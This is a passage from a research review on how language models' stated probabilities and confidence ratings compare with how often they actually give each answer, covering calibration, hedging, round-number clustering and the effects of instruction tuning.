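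Gemini 3.1 Pro's description of the games was about three times closer to the human data than Centaur's samples were, so sampling from Centaur isn't the most accurate way to estimate a population. Centaur is more useful when a simulation needs a separate reply for each person and the replies must vary as much as people's do.

Even in simple problems, a model can choose the right probability but favour one answer when it completes a sentence. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) tested 11 open models, such as Llama 3 70B. They had each model choose the probability of an outcome from several options. They also gave it an unfinished sentence, such as one ending "the die lands on face", and read the probabilities of the next token. For a fair die, most of the larger models chose the right probability, but their next-token probabilities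 favoured the first face.

The result reversed when the sentence contained partial information about the roll. For a die that had landed on an even face greater than two, ten of the 11 models chose a wrong probability at least 95% of the time. Their next-token probabilities largely ruled out the impossible faces, and in eight of the models no face's probability was off by more than 0.12. Mondal and colleagues' results show that the advantage of describing over sampling depends on whether the model can work out the right description. They don't show how these models would follow a target, because an unfinished sentence isn't a request for a random draw.

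### When one answer is the right response

A defender of these models could say that they are doing what developers trained them to do, which is to give the best answer. Wagner and Abend provide the terms for judging this. They distinguish distribution estimation, where a model should reproduce the probabilities of all the outcomes, from response prediction, where it returns one answer that is then scored. The best possible response predictor first estimates the probabilities and then picks the largest:

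$$f(x) = \arg\max_y \, p(y \mid x)$$

As in the earlier Vienna example, such a predictor can rightly give the same answer in every call while stating a much flatter distribution.

This may also explain why models fail at random draws. A model may treat the 70/30 instruction as a request to guess the outcome of a draw, and A is always the best guess. Wagner and Abend suggest that phrasing a prompt as a question directs a model towards prediction, where giving one answer can be optimal. Always answering A is still incorrect, because the user asked for a draw.

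In the gene-sequencing problem, B is the better guess for any single ambiguous fragment, with a 60% chance of being right. But if 1,000 such fragments arrive and the model assigns them all to B, the totals become 1,000 for A and 2,500 for B, and gene A's share falls from 40% to 29%. The user asked for accurate totals, which requires the guesses to vary.

Simulated respondents are harder to classify, because researchers use them for two purposes. To predict what a particular person will say, the model should give that person's most likely answer. In the example where 60% of every group agrees, always predicting agreement is right 60% of the time, compared with 52% for random draws in the right proportions. Random draws are better for reproducing the variety in a population. Huang and colleagues' rankings of 20 models reflect this trade-off. Centaur came second at matching distributions and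 18th at predicting individuals, while Claude Opus 4.6 came ninth and third. Claude Opus 5 still did fairly well at both, coming third on distributions and first on individuals.

When a model is asked for a random draw, a single reply can't show whether it would keep giving the same answer. "A", for example, is a valid response to a 70/30 instruction. Jang and colleagues therefore argue that developers should evaluate models on repeated calls, and that rewarding single answers in training favours models that repeat their best answer.

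## When do models state more certainty than their repeated answers show?

On factual questions, models often state confidence near the top of the scale even though their repeated answers vary. Suppose a user asks a model in ten separate calls which year a bridge opened. The model answers 1932 in six calls and other years in four. When the user asks how likely 1932 is to be correct, the model states 95%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because a model that gave 1932 95% of the time would give it six or fewer times in only about one in 1,000 sets of ten calls.

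However, the 95% is verbalized confidence, which is a claim about the bridge, while the 60% is sample agreement, which describes how consistently the model answers. Whether the two should match depends on how well each predicts correct answers.

### What would make confidence and agreement match

If a model's average stated confidence differs from its average agreement across repeated samples, at least one of the two is miscalibrated. Agreement is calibrated if, across many questions, answers given in 60% of samples are right 60% of the time, and likewise at every other level; stated confidence is calibrated if the same holds for the probabilities the model states. When both are calibrated, both averages equal the share of correct answers, so they equal each other.

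A model's stated confidence in an answer and how often it gives that answer could still differ on a single question, because the stated confidence may use information that had no effect on the samples. For example, the model may recall that the bridge's architect died in 1933 only when it rates its answer.

The assumption about samples holds well for base models that give short answers, but it often fails when models reason before answering. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even though it often made up well under 100% of the samples. If the bridge question were like those problems, 95% would be a good estimate for 1932 and 60% would be too low.

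But even without any assumption about calibration, varying answers can show overconfidence if the stated probability stays high when the answer changes. The bridge opened in only one year, so at most six of the ten answers can be right. If the model states 95% for whichever year it gives, it is overconfident on this question whatever the correct year is. It could avoid this by stating 95% when it answers 1932 and a low probability when it gives any other year.

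### Ratings that hardly move

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier tests in which small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters) stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were correct.

Some much larger models do the same. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), question-answering agents rated their answers from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers at 90 or above. In the "clean" condition, those answers averaged 98.5, but only 82.9% were right. Not all capable models rate almost every answer that high. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale, and its answers in the same range averaged 94.5 and were right 94.8% of the time. In the "buried" condition, Fable 5 became mildly overconfident, with an average rating of 93.5 and 88.9% of answers right, while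 GPT-5.6 Sol's figures hardly changed.

How certain a model claims to be also depends on how it is asked to answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on scenarios where it should have been uncertain. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, in 27% when it could abstain, and in 80% when it had to pick a number on a coarse scale.

These results compare confidence with accuracy, or with scenarios that call for doubt. They don't show how often the models would have repeated their answers. Researchers who have measured how often answers repeat have mostly compared that rate with the wording of the answers, not with a stated percentage.

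### The faithfulness score

The usual measure comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They take an answer $A$, draw $k$ more answers to the same question, and define the model's intrinsic confidence as the share that don't contradict $A$:

$$\mathrm{conf}(A) = \frac{k-m}{k}$$

Here $m$ is the number of new answers that contradict $A$. Yona and colleagues set $k$ to 20. Intrinsic confidence is nearly the same as sample agreement, but a vague reply such as "the early 1930s" doesn't contradict 1932, so it counts in favour of that date.

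The expressed confidence, which they call decisiveness, is the probability that a reader would give the answer from its wording alone. A second model, Gemini Ultra, assigned it. Its scores for phrases such as "highly likely" generally agreed with a survey of how people read those phrases. For a response with $n$ assertions, the faithfulness score is

$$F = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\mathrm{dec}(A_j)-\mathrm{conf}(A_j)\right|$$

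If the model in the bridge example words its answer so that readers take it as 95% certain, the score is 1 − 0.35, or 0.65. A hedge that readers take as 25% certain would also score 0.65, so the score doesn't show whether a model sounds too certain or too doubtful.

A plain average of these scores would be high for a model whose answers rarely vary, even if it never signals doubt. For example, if a model always sounds fully certain, and its samples agree completely on 90 questions but only 20% of the time on the other 10, its average score is 0.92. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten equal-width bins by intrinsic confidence, average the scores within each bin, and then average over the bins. In this example, only two bins contain answers, so the result is (1.0 + 0.2)/2, or 0.6. When answers are spread over all ten bins, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

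Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that has no relation to intrinsic confidence, but that is too low for a model that hedges. If every answer conveys the same confidence $c$, the score is

$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(c^2+(1-c)^2\right)$$

which is 0.5 when $c$ is 1 but 0.75 when $c$ is 0.5. A model that called every answer a coin flip would thus score 0.75 while telling the reader nothing about which answers are shaky.

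In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini on two sets of factual questions, PopQA and Natural Questions, and none of the models reached that level. With an ordinary prompt, the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57, because none of the models hedged. Yet on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the highest average intrinsic confidence was only about 0.8. When the prompt told the models to hedge if they were uncertain, the best score rose to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA. The models started to hedge, but often on answers they gave consistently, and they still sounded certain about many answers that varied.

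### Whether the hedges mean anything

A model might use hedges differently from people but still use them consistently. If it said "perhaps" only when about 90% of its sampled answers agreed, a reader who knew this could tell how confident the model was. Liu and Cohan tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). They ran 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets and calculated each model's average intrinsic confidence when it used each hedge.

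These averages were fairly informative within one dataset. For GPT-5, they differed by an average of 0.11 from the intrinsic confidence of new sentences with the same hedge. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one dataset to another, the error rose to 0.26. A reader who had learned how much confidence "probably" indicates in GPT-5's answers to trivia questions would often misread the word on other tasks.

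Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with an error of 0.08 within datasets and 0.12 between them. But its confidence varied very little from one hedge to another, which makes that confidence easy to predict and leaves readers little to infer from the choice of hedge.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but largely because they distinguished between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between datasets was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without a hedge. Whether this model hedges is therefore much more informative than which hedge it uses.

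They also compared how models use these phrases with how people read them. The mismatch tended to be largest for phrases models used when their samples mostly agreed. When agreement is near 1, a large mismatch can only mean the wording sounds too doubtful. So even on factual questions, models don't always express more certainty than their samples show.

### Reasoning models

Models that reason at length produce more text in which they can express doubt. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested seven models on mathematics, science, law and other reasoning tasks. They measured agreement one step at a time, because two lines of reasoning can reach the same answer by different routes. For each step, they gave the model the question and the earlier steps, drew ten continuations, and had a judge count how many were consistent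 with the original step.

The table compares this agreement with how decisive the wording is for two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (a small model trained on a larger one's reasoning) and QwQ-32B.

| Dataset | DeepSeek 8B, wording | DeepSeek 8B, agreement | QwQ-32B, wording | QwQ-32B, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
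| MuSR (multi-step puzzles) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The DeepSeek model sounded more certain than its agreement warranted on four of the five datasets, while QwQ-32B sounded less certain on all five. These averages hide how poorly wording and agreement matched within each dataset. Over all five, the DeepSeek model's average certainty in wording was within 0.04 of its average agreement, but its binned faithfulness score was only 0.66 because the doubt it expressed often didn't correspond to low agreement. Gani and colleagues averaged over only the range of agreement that each model's reasoning covered, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024.

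Training on reasoning can make a model sound less sure without making it less certain internally. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other researchers had trained on long reasoning examples. On SuperGPQA, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 with this training, as the model questioned and corrected itself more. A confidence measure based on the model's internal activity rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

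The conclusion depends on the confidence measure, however. Across all the models and tasks, step agreement had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with a response's decisiveness, but 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities. Step agreement differs from agreement on the final answer, since a model can phrase its steps in many ways and still always reach the same answer.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

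Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to stand by its answer. This could explain a mismatch between the stated percentage and the spread of the model's repeated answers. In the experiment, a model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know." The model had not been told about this choice when it gave the rating.

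Kumaran tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2 Think, on up to four sets of questions. The study measured how well ratings of the models' answers predicted two things: whether an answer was correct, and whether the model later kept or withheld it. It used AUROC for both. For correctness, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On average, AUROC was 0.16 higher for the model's later choice than for correctness.

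That difference is weak evidence on its own, because if a model withholds every answer it rates below some threshold, its ratings will predict its choices perfectly, even if they are sincere but poor estimates of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could predict. In the models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the later choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

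When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the token probabilities show how often it would give each answer if sampled repeatedly, apart from the rescaling that Kumaran applied to calibrate them. The ratings therefore reflected something besides how often the model would give an answer and whether that answer was correct. In the bridge example, a rating of 95% may partly mean "I would give this answer to a user", much as the reports of exactly 0% for harmful behavior seemed to express a policy instead of a frequency.

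Kumaran found similar evidence inside one model, Gemma 4 31B. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity just after it answered, before it saw the second prompt, predicted its later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.66.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment on four models. Ratings helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after controlling for token probabilities, but they were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

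In both experiments, the model rated its certainty after seeing its own answer. This may bias the rating upward, though most users would also ask for a rating this way. Neither experiment compared the ratings with how much the model's answers varied over repeated calls, so both give only indirect evidence about that variation. The evidence is especially indirect for reasoning models, because their final token probabilities omit the variation between lines of reasoning.

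### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model's expressed confidence should describe its own answers, so that "I am confident" would mean the model would probably give the same answer again. They put current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7 on the binned faithfulness score.

They argue that a model may have no way to tell which of its answers are wrong, but the spread of its answers depends only on the model itself. They simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions. To cut its errors to 5% by declining to answer, it had to give up 52% of its correct answers. If it hedged instead, it could keep them all. They accept that a model may still be consistently wrong, and call such errors "honest mistakes".

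These mistakes can be very common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, a July 2026 audit, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, drawing 50 answers per question at temperature 1. The table gives the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. Calibration error is the average difference between agreement and accuracy within groups of answers that have similar agreement.

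| Model | Average agreement | Most common answer correct | Calibration error | Wrong when at least 80% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.36 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.30 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers and had the worst calibration. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, but that answer was wrong almost half the time. If it had stated 89% confidence every time, the average gap between its stated confidence and its sample agreement would have been zero. Even if developers trained a model to state its sample agreement exactly, readers would still trust it far too much on these questions.

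The course members didn't record which versions of the models they used, so the audit included a new test of two fixed versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than GPT-4.1 mini (agreement of 0.89 against 0.82), but both were right 48% of the time. Results were similar in a small check of Anthropic's models, where Claude Opus 4.7 had an average agreement of 0.94 and was right on 58% of the questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent and was right on 63%.

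Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When the audit shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before on only 56% of the questions. Some errors also seem to come from misconceptions that models share. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, about twice as many as expected by chance. A few of the official answers may also be wrong, which would make the models look worse than they are.

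On easier questions, stated confidence can be a better guide than repeated answers to whether a model is right. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested models from two families on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. All three samples repeated the wrong answer for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These figures are rough because there were so few errors, and more samples might have narrowed the difference, since three allow only four levels of agreement. Still, lowering these models' stated confidence to match their samples would probably have made it less useful.

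### Why the gap changes direction

Where stated distributions were flatter, the models had to divide 100% among several options or describe all the answers they might give. Both requests draw attention to alternatives. A request for confidence concerns one answer, usually one the model has just given, so the model can reply without considering others. It might state 95% for 1932 when asked about that year alone, but much less if it had to assign percentages to five possible years.

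The other difference is how much the answers vary. GPT-4o gave the same letter in all 200 calls when it was told to draw at random, so a forecast that gave any other letter some probability would have been too flat. Answers to obscure factual questions vary more, so a high stated probability can exceed the share of calls that give the same answer. A model that states 90% for everything will understate the frequency of an answer it always gives by 10 points, and overstate the frequency of one it gives in six calls out of ten by 30 points.

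## Do stated probabilities cluster at round numbers?

When a model states how likely its answer is to be correct, the number is usually a multiple of five. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found this in all four models it tested, with most values between 80% and 100%. A model that used every whole number from 0 to 100 equally often would state a multiple of five only about 21% of the time.

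Dai and Wang (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Beyond 0–100*, first released in March 2026 as *Rescaling Confidence*. They gave six models 1,000 questions from the knowledge test MMLU, 1,319 school arithmetic problems, and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). The temperature was 0. The table gives averages over the three sets of questions.

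| Model | Reports at multiples of five | Most common value (share of reports) | Accuracy at that value | Distinct values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 95 (42%) | 85% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 100 (68%) | 79% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 90 (36%) | 79% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90% | 90 (39%) | 76% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 92% | 95 (51%) | 83% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95% | 100 (56%) | 71% | 15 |

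Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Dai and Wang also give entropies, but these are too low to be consistent with those shares. For GPT-5.2, the shares of the most common value and the top three values imply an entropy of at least 1.85 bits, but the paper gives 1.42.

### Few values leave few thresholds

People often use stated confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to reject or check by hand. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé tested how well this works when a model uses only a few values. They had Qwen3-32B label 872 sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. Its stated confidence took only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98) and was exactly 95 more than half the time.

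Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the labels left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. An operator who needed 98% would have to reject 39.7%, because the labels in between all had the same stated confidence.

The operator could also break the tie at random. The published figures imply about 14 errors among the 667 labels kept at the lower threshold and 7 among the 527 kept at the higher one. Rejecting 22 of the 140 tied labels at random would bring accuracy to 98% on average, with about 26% of all labels rejected. Having few distinct values thus does less harm than the jump suggests, though equally confident labels would be selected for a second look at random.

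Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a way to recover finer values. Qwen3-32B writes 95 as two tokens, 9 and 5, and at each position it also gives some probability to the other digits. They average over those digits:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P_1(d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P_2(d)$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities of each digit in the tens and units positions. This increased the number of values from eight to 630, and the operator could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels, which is no better than breaking ties at random at this one threshold. Across four datasets, the AUROC for separating right from wrong labels rose only from 0.661 to 0.670.

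Agreement between repeated answers can also be a coarse measure. With four samples, as in this study, it can only be a multiple of 25%, and even 50 samples give steps of two percentage points. This affects comparisons with stated confidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues scored five methods by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of labels rejected. Agreement scored best, at 0.808, when they joined the available thresholds with straight lines, but worst, at 0.683, when they let accuracy change only at a real threshold. Stated confidence fell less, from 0.758 to 0.713. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when every label is rejected, so a straight line to that point credits a method with accuracy that none of its thresholds achieves.

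### Common numbers or coarse categories?

Dai and Wang suggest that models prefer round numbers because those numbers are common in training text. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) found in *Navigating the Grey Area* that some percentages are far more common than others in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Alternatively, a model may distinguish only a few levels of confidence, such as "fairly sure" and "almost certain", and use one number for each.

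Unusual scales help to separate these explanations. If a model's categories correspond to fixed probabilities such as 90% and 95%, then on a scale from 0 to 73 it should report 95% as 69, which is not a multiple of five. But between 71% and 83% of each model's reports on that scale were multiples of five, compared with 20% of the available numbers. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was between 58% and 68%, and as many as 21% of a model's reports fell well outside the range. The models therefore tended to give round numbers whatever the scale, and not only particular probabilities. They could still have had coarse categories if they chose a category first and then a round number near it.

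Dai and Wang also examined the next-token probabilities of two open models on MMLU. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five received 92.4% of the probability of the most likely tokens in Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1% in Qwen3-235B. On a 0–20 scale, their share fell to 67.3% and 69.8%, still well above the 24% they would receive if the probability were spread evenly over all 21 numbers. Part of the preference on this scale may be for 20 itself, which also represents absolute certainty.

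The token-level shares correlated closely with the share of round numbers in the written reports, at 0.93 for Maverick and 0.91 for Qwen3-235B. Dai and Wang consider this consistent with their explanation, but the two measures should agree whatever caused the preference, because the software chooses each written number using these same probabilities. A model that had learned to report in coarse categories would show the same correlation. The token probabilities do establish that the clustering isn't just a side effect of always taking the top token at temperature 0. Finding out where the preference came from would take a comparison with counts from the models' own training text. If Qwen3-235B splits numbers into digits as Qwen3-32B does, no single token stands for 95, and Dai and Wang don't explain how they combined the digits.

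Language models don't favor round numbers in every task. When Ansari asked instruction-tuned models for a random whole number, they almost never gave a multiple of 10, and in the range up to 100 their most common favorite was 42. A general preference for common numbers therefore doesn't explain why stated probabilities cluster at round numbers. If the clustering comes from training text, it must come from how people write numbers in a particular context, such as when they state how sure they are.

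There is also evidence that the reports depend on more than number habits. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B as it rated its answers in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They replaced the activity at the line break just after an answer with activity from a question where the model had been less confident. The rating fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Activity at this point also explained much of the variation in ratings that the probabilities of the answer's tokens did not. The model apparently evaluates its answer before anyone asks for a rating. In the main experiments, the model chose from a list of confidence categories, so the results don't show how it would turn this evaluation into a number.

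These results fit a combination of the two explanations, in which an internal evaluation determines roughly how high the stated probability is and the model's tendency to write round numbers determines the exact figure. The small gain from averaging over digits suggests that this tendency loses a little information.

### Do other scales make confidence more informative?

Dai and Wang also compared scales by metacognitive efficiency, a measure of how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, given how good the model is at the task. It is 0 if confidence contains no information about correctness and 1 if it contains all that is available. Across the six models and Llama 3 8B, it averaged 0.70 on a 0–5 scale, 0.77 on 0–10, 0.82 on 0–20, 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100. All seven models did better on 0–20 than on 0–100, though GPT-5.2 improved only from 0.92 to 0.95,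 and Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. Both gains were the same at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.

The comparison depends partly on a cut-off, because the measure counts a report as high confidence only if it exceeds a fixed fraction of the scale, either 0.9 or 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.9, only a 10 counts as high on the 0–10 scale, while both 19 and 20 count on the 0–20 scale. This may be part of the reason the coarser scales scored lower. AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale.

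Raising the bottom of the scale made the models' stated confidence less informative. On a scale from 60 (no confidence) to 100 (certainty), GPT-5.2's efficiency fell to 0.69. A 90 on this scale is 75% of the way from no confidence to certainty, but none of the six models adjusted its numbers much, and their reports stayed near the top of the range.

Other comparisons are mixed. *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) found that a 0–10 scale and verbal labels both worked better than a 0–100 scale for Llama 3 8B on MMLU. Merdjanovska and colleagues found almost no difference between 0–9 and 0–100 scales for Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

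Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that some smaller scales increased errors. In a preregistered test, four models, including Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B, estimated probabilities that have an exact answer under Bayes' rule. Replacing the 0–100 scale with 0–13 or 0–15 increased the average error by 7 to 12 percentage points. This doesn't contradict the advantage of 0–20, because scores on the 0–13 and 0–15 scales are awkward to convert to percentages, while each step on a 0–20 scale is exactly five points. Jhang also measured errors in a calculated probability rather than how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. But the result suggests that the advantage of 0–20 won't extend to every scale with fewer numbers.

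### How much of the gap can rounding cause?

Rounding to the nearest multiple of five moves each option by at most 2.5 percentage points. For $k$ options, the total variation distance between the original distribution $p$ and the rounded one $\tilde p$ is therefore at most

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,\tilde p) \le \tfrac{1}{2} \times k \times 0.025 = 0.0125\,k$$

This limit is 0.025 for two options, 0.05 for four and 0.125 for ten. Sometimes the rounded percentages don't add up to 100%. For example, 34%, 33% and 33% would all become 35%, so the model has to lower one of them to 30%. The limit still holds if the model chooses the closest set of multiples of 5% that adds up to 100%.

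Rounding can increase or reduce the distance between the stated and sampled distributions, but by no more than this amount. In the diaper experiment, which had three options and a distance of about 0.5 at low prices, rounding could explain less than a tenth of the gap. With two options, the average effect is about 0.0125 if the unrounded percentages are evenly spread. That is about as large as the average error from chance in 1,000 calls, so a study with 50 calls per question would probably not detect it.

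Rounding to the nearest 5% moves a probability by at most 2.5 points, so it can't explain a model that states 95% for nearly everything, even when the chance is 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions where it stated 100%. Rounding can account for at most 2.5 points of that 21-point gap, and the rest is overstated confidence.

Rounding matters most near 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives one of a question's two possible answers in 1% of calls but rounds this to 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.01, but a logarithmic score becomes infinite the first time the answer appears, which has an 87% chance of happening within 200 calls. If the model states 5% instead, the penalty is 0.036 bits per answer. If it states 50% for an answer it gives 52% of the time, the penalty is only about 0.001 bits. The difference between 0% and 1% can also matter in practice, since an agent that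 takes a harmful action in 1% of runs will take it about 100 times in 10,000 runs.

Models don't always round to multiples of five at the ends of the scale. In one case Jhang describes, GPT-6.1 Sol stated a 2% chance that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. When asked for five estimates of the same probability, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. This is only one example, but like the 98 among Qwen3-32B's eight values, it suggests models may use finer steps where small differences matter more.

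### Rounding in forecasts of a model's own answers

No study appears to have measured how often self-predictions fall on round numbers other than zero. Some of the many zeros in Blandfort and Pawar's tests could be estimates below 2.5% that the models rounded down, but rounding doesn't easily explain why zeros were less common when the models were asked about a typical AI assistant. Self-predictions aren't always multiples of 0.05, since Claude Opus 4.7 gave a forecast of 0.92 in Zeng and colleagues' parentheses example.

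The nearest evidence from percentages that must add up to 100 comes from investment advice. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that, without web search, between 89% and 100% of the portfolio shares that models recommended were multiples of five. With web search, this fell to between 63% and 69% for the GPT-5.4 models, but only from 100% to 96% for GPT-4o. The GPT-5.4 models can evidently use other percentages, and how often they do so depends on what is in the prompt. However, a portfolio share is a recommendation, so 20% may be the exact share intended rather than a rounded figure, whereas a model's forecast of its own answers can be checked against the answers it later gives.

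Some researchers avoid the problem by not using the written number. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, asked eight models to rate their own states, such as happiness and focus, from 0 to 9, then averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The same method could distinguish a 1% forecast from a 3% forecast when the model writes 0% for both, but the ratings in this study described the model's current state, not its future answers.

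## How does the gap differ between base and instruction-tuned models?

To see how instruction tuning changes the gap, a researcher needs the stated and sampled distributions of both a base model and the instruction-tuned model made from it. All four are necessary because tuning could concentrate the samples on fewer answers without changing the stated probabilities, which would widen the gap, or it could concentrate both, which might leave the gap unchanged.

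Researchers have measured the sampled side many times. How much they know about the stated side depends on what they asked for:

| Request | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast how often it would give each answer | Sampled only | Stated and sampled |
| Reproduce a target distribution | Both, for one model | Both |
| Say how likely one answer is to be correct | Both | Both |

No study appears to have asked a base model to predict its own answers and then counted how often it gave each one. How tuning changes the gap in self-prediction is therefore unknown, and the evidence comes from the other two requests.

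### Following a target before and after tuning

Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions. They sampled each model 200 times, one answer per call, for each of five target distributions: an even split over five numbers, a fair coin, a 70/30 split and two uneven five-way splits. The table gives the average total variation distance from the targets.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
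|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Even a perfect sampler would miss its target by about 0.04 on average, by chance, so the base models weren't accurate either. They did worst on the two uneven five-way targets, which they missed by 0.30 to 0.37. But the tuned models did worse than the base models in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was the 70/30 split, where the tuned Llama came within 0.02 of the target and its base model missed by 0.15. On every target, the tuned Qwen was as far off as a model that always gives one of the target's most likely answers.

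The prompts differed, which could explain part of this. The base models saw three worked examples before the test question, because they don't reliably follow a bare instruction, and the tuned models saw only the instruction, in chat format. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which every model got the same three examples and only the weights changed. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ are the weights before and after tuning, the experiment used

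$$\theta(a) = \theta_{\text{base}} + a\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $a = 0$ gives the base model, $a = 1$ gives the tuned model, and $a = 1.25$ goes a quarter further in the same direction. The table gives the average distance from the five targets for Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo-2 7B, a model whose developers released every stage of its training. The OLMo-2 update covers only the first stage of tuning.

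| $a$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The average probability of Qwen's most likely answer rose from 0.59 in the base model to 0.85 in the tuned one, and to 0.95 at $a = 1.25$. The tuned Qwen missed the targets by 0.46 with the examples and by 0.54 in chat format, so the difference in prompts accounts for roughly a quarter of the increase in the first comparison, and the change in weights for the rest.

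Additional training alone doesn't have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model and was trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, with no instruction tuning. It missed the targets by 0.168, slightly less than the base model's 0.203.

Jang and colleagues could test OLMo-2 after each stage of tuning. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example replies, raised the distance from 0.236 to 0.321. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, raised it to 0.411. Reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check raised it to 0.442. Each stage started from the result of the one before, so these figures don't show what any stage alone would do to a base model.

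### One pair with all four measurements

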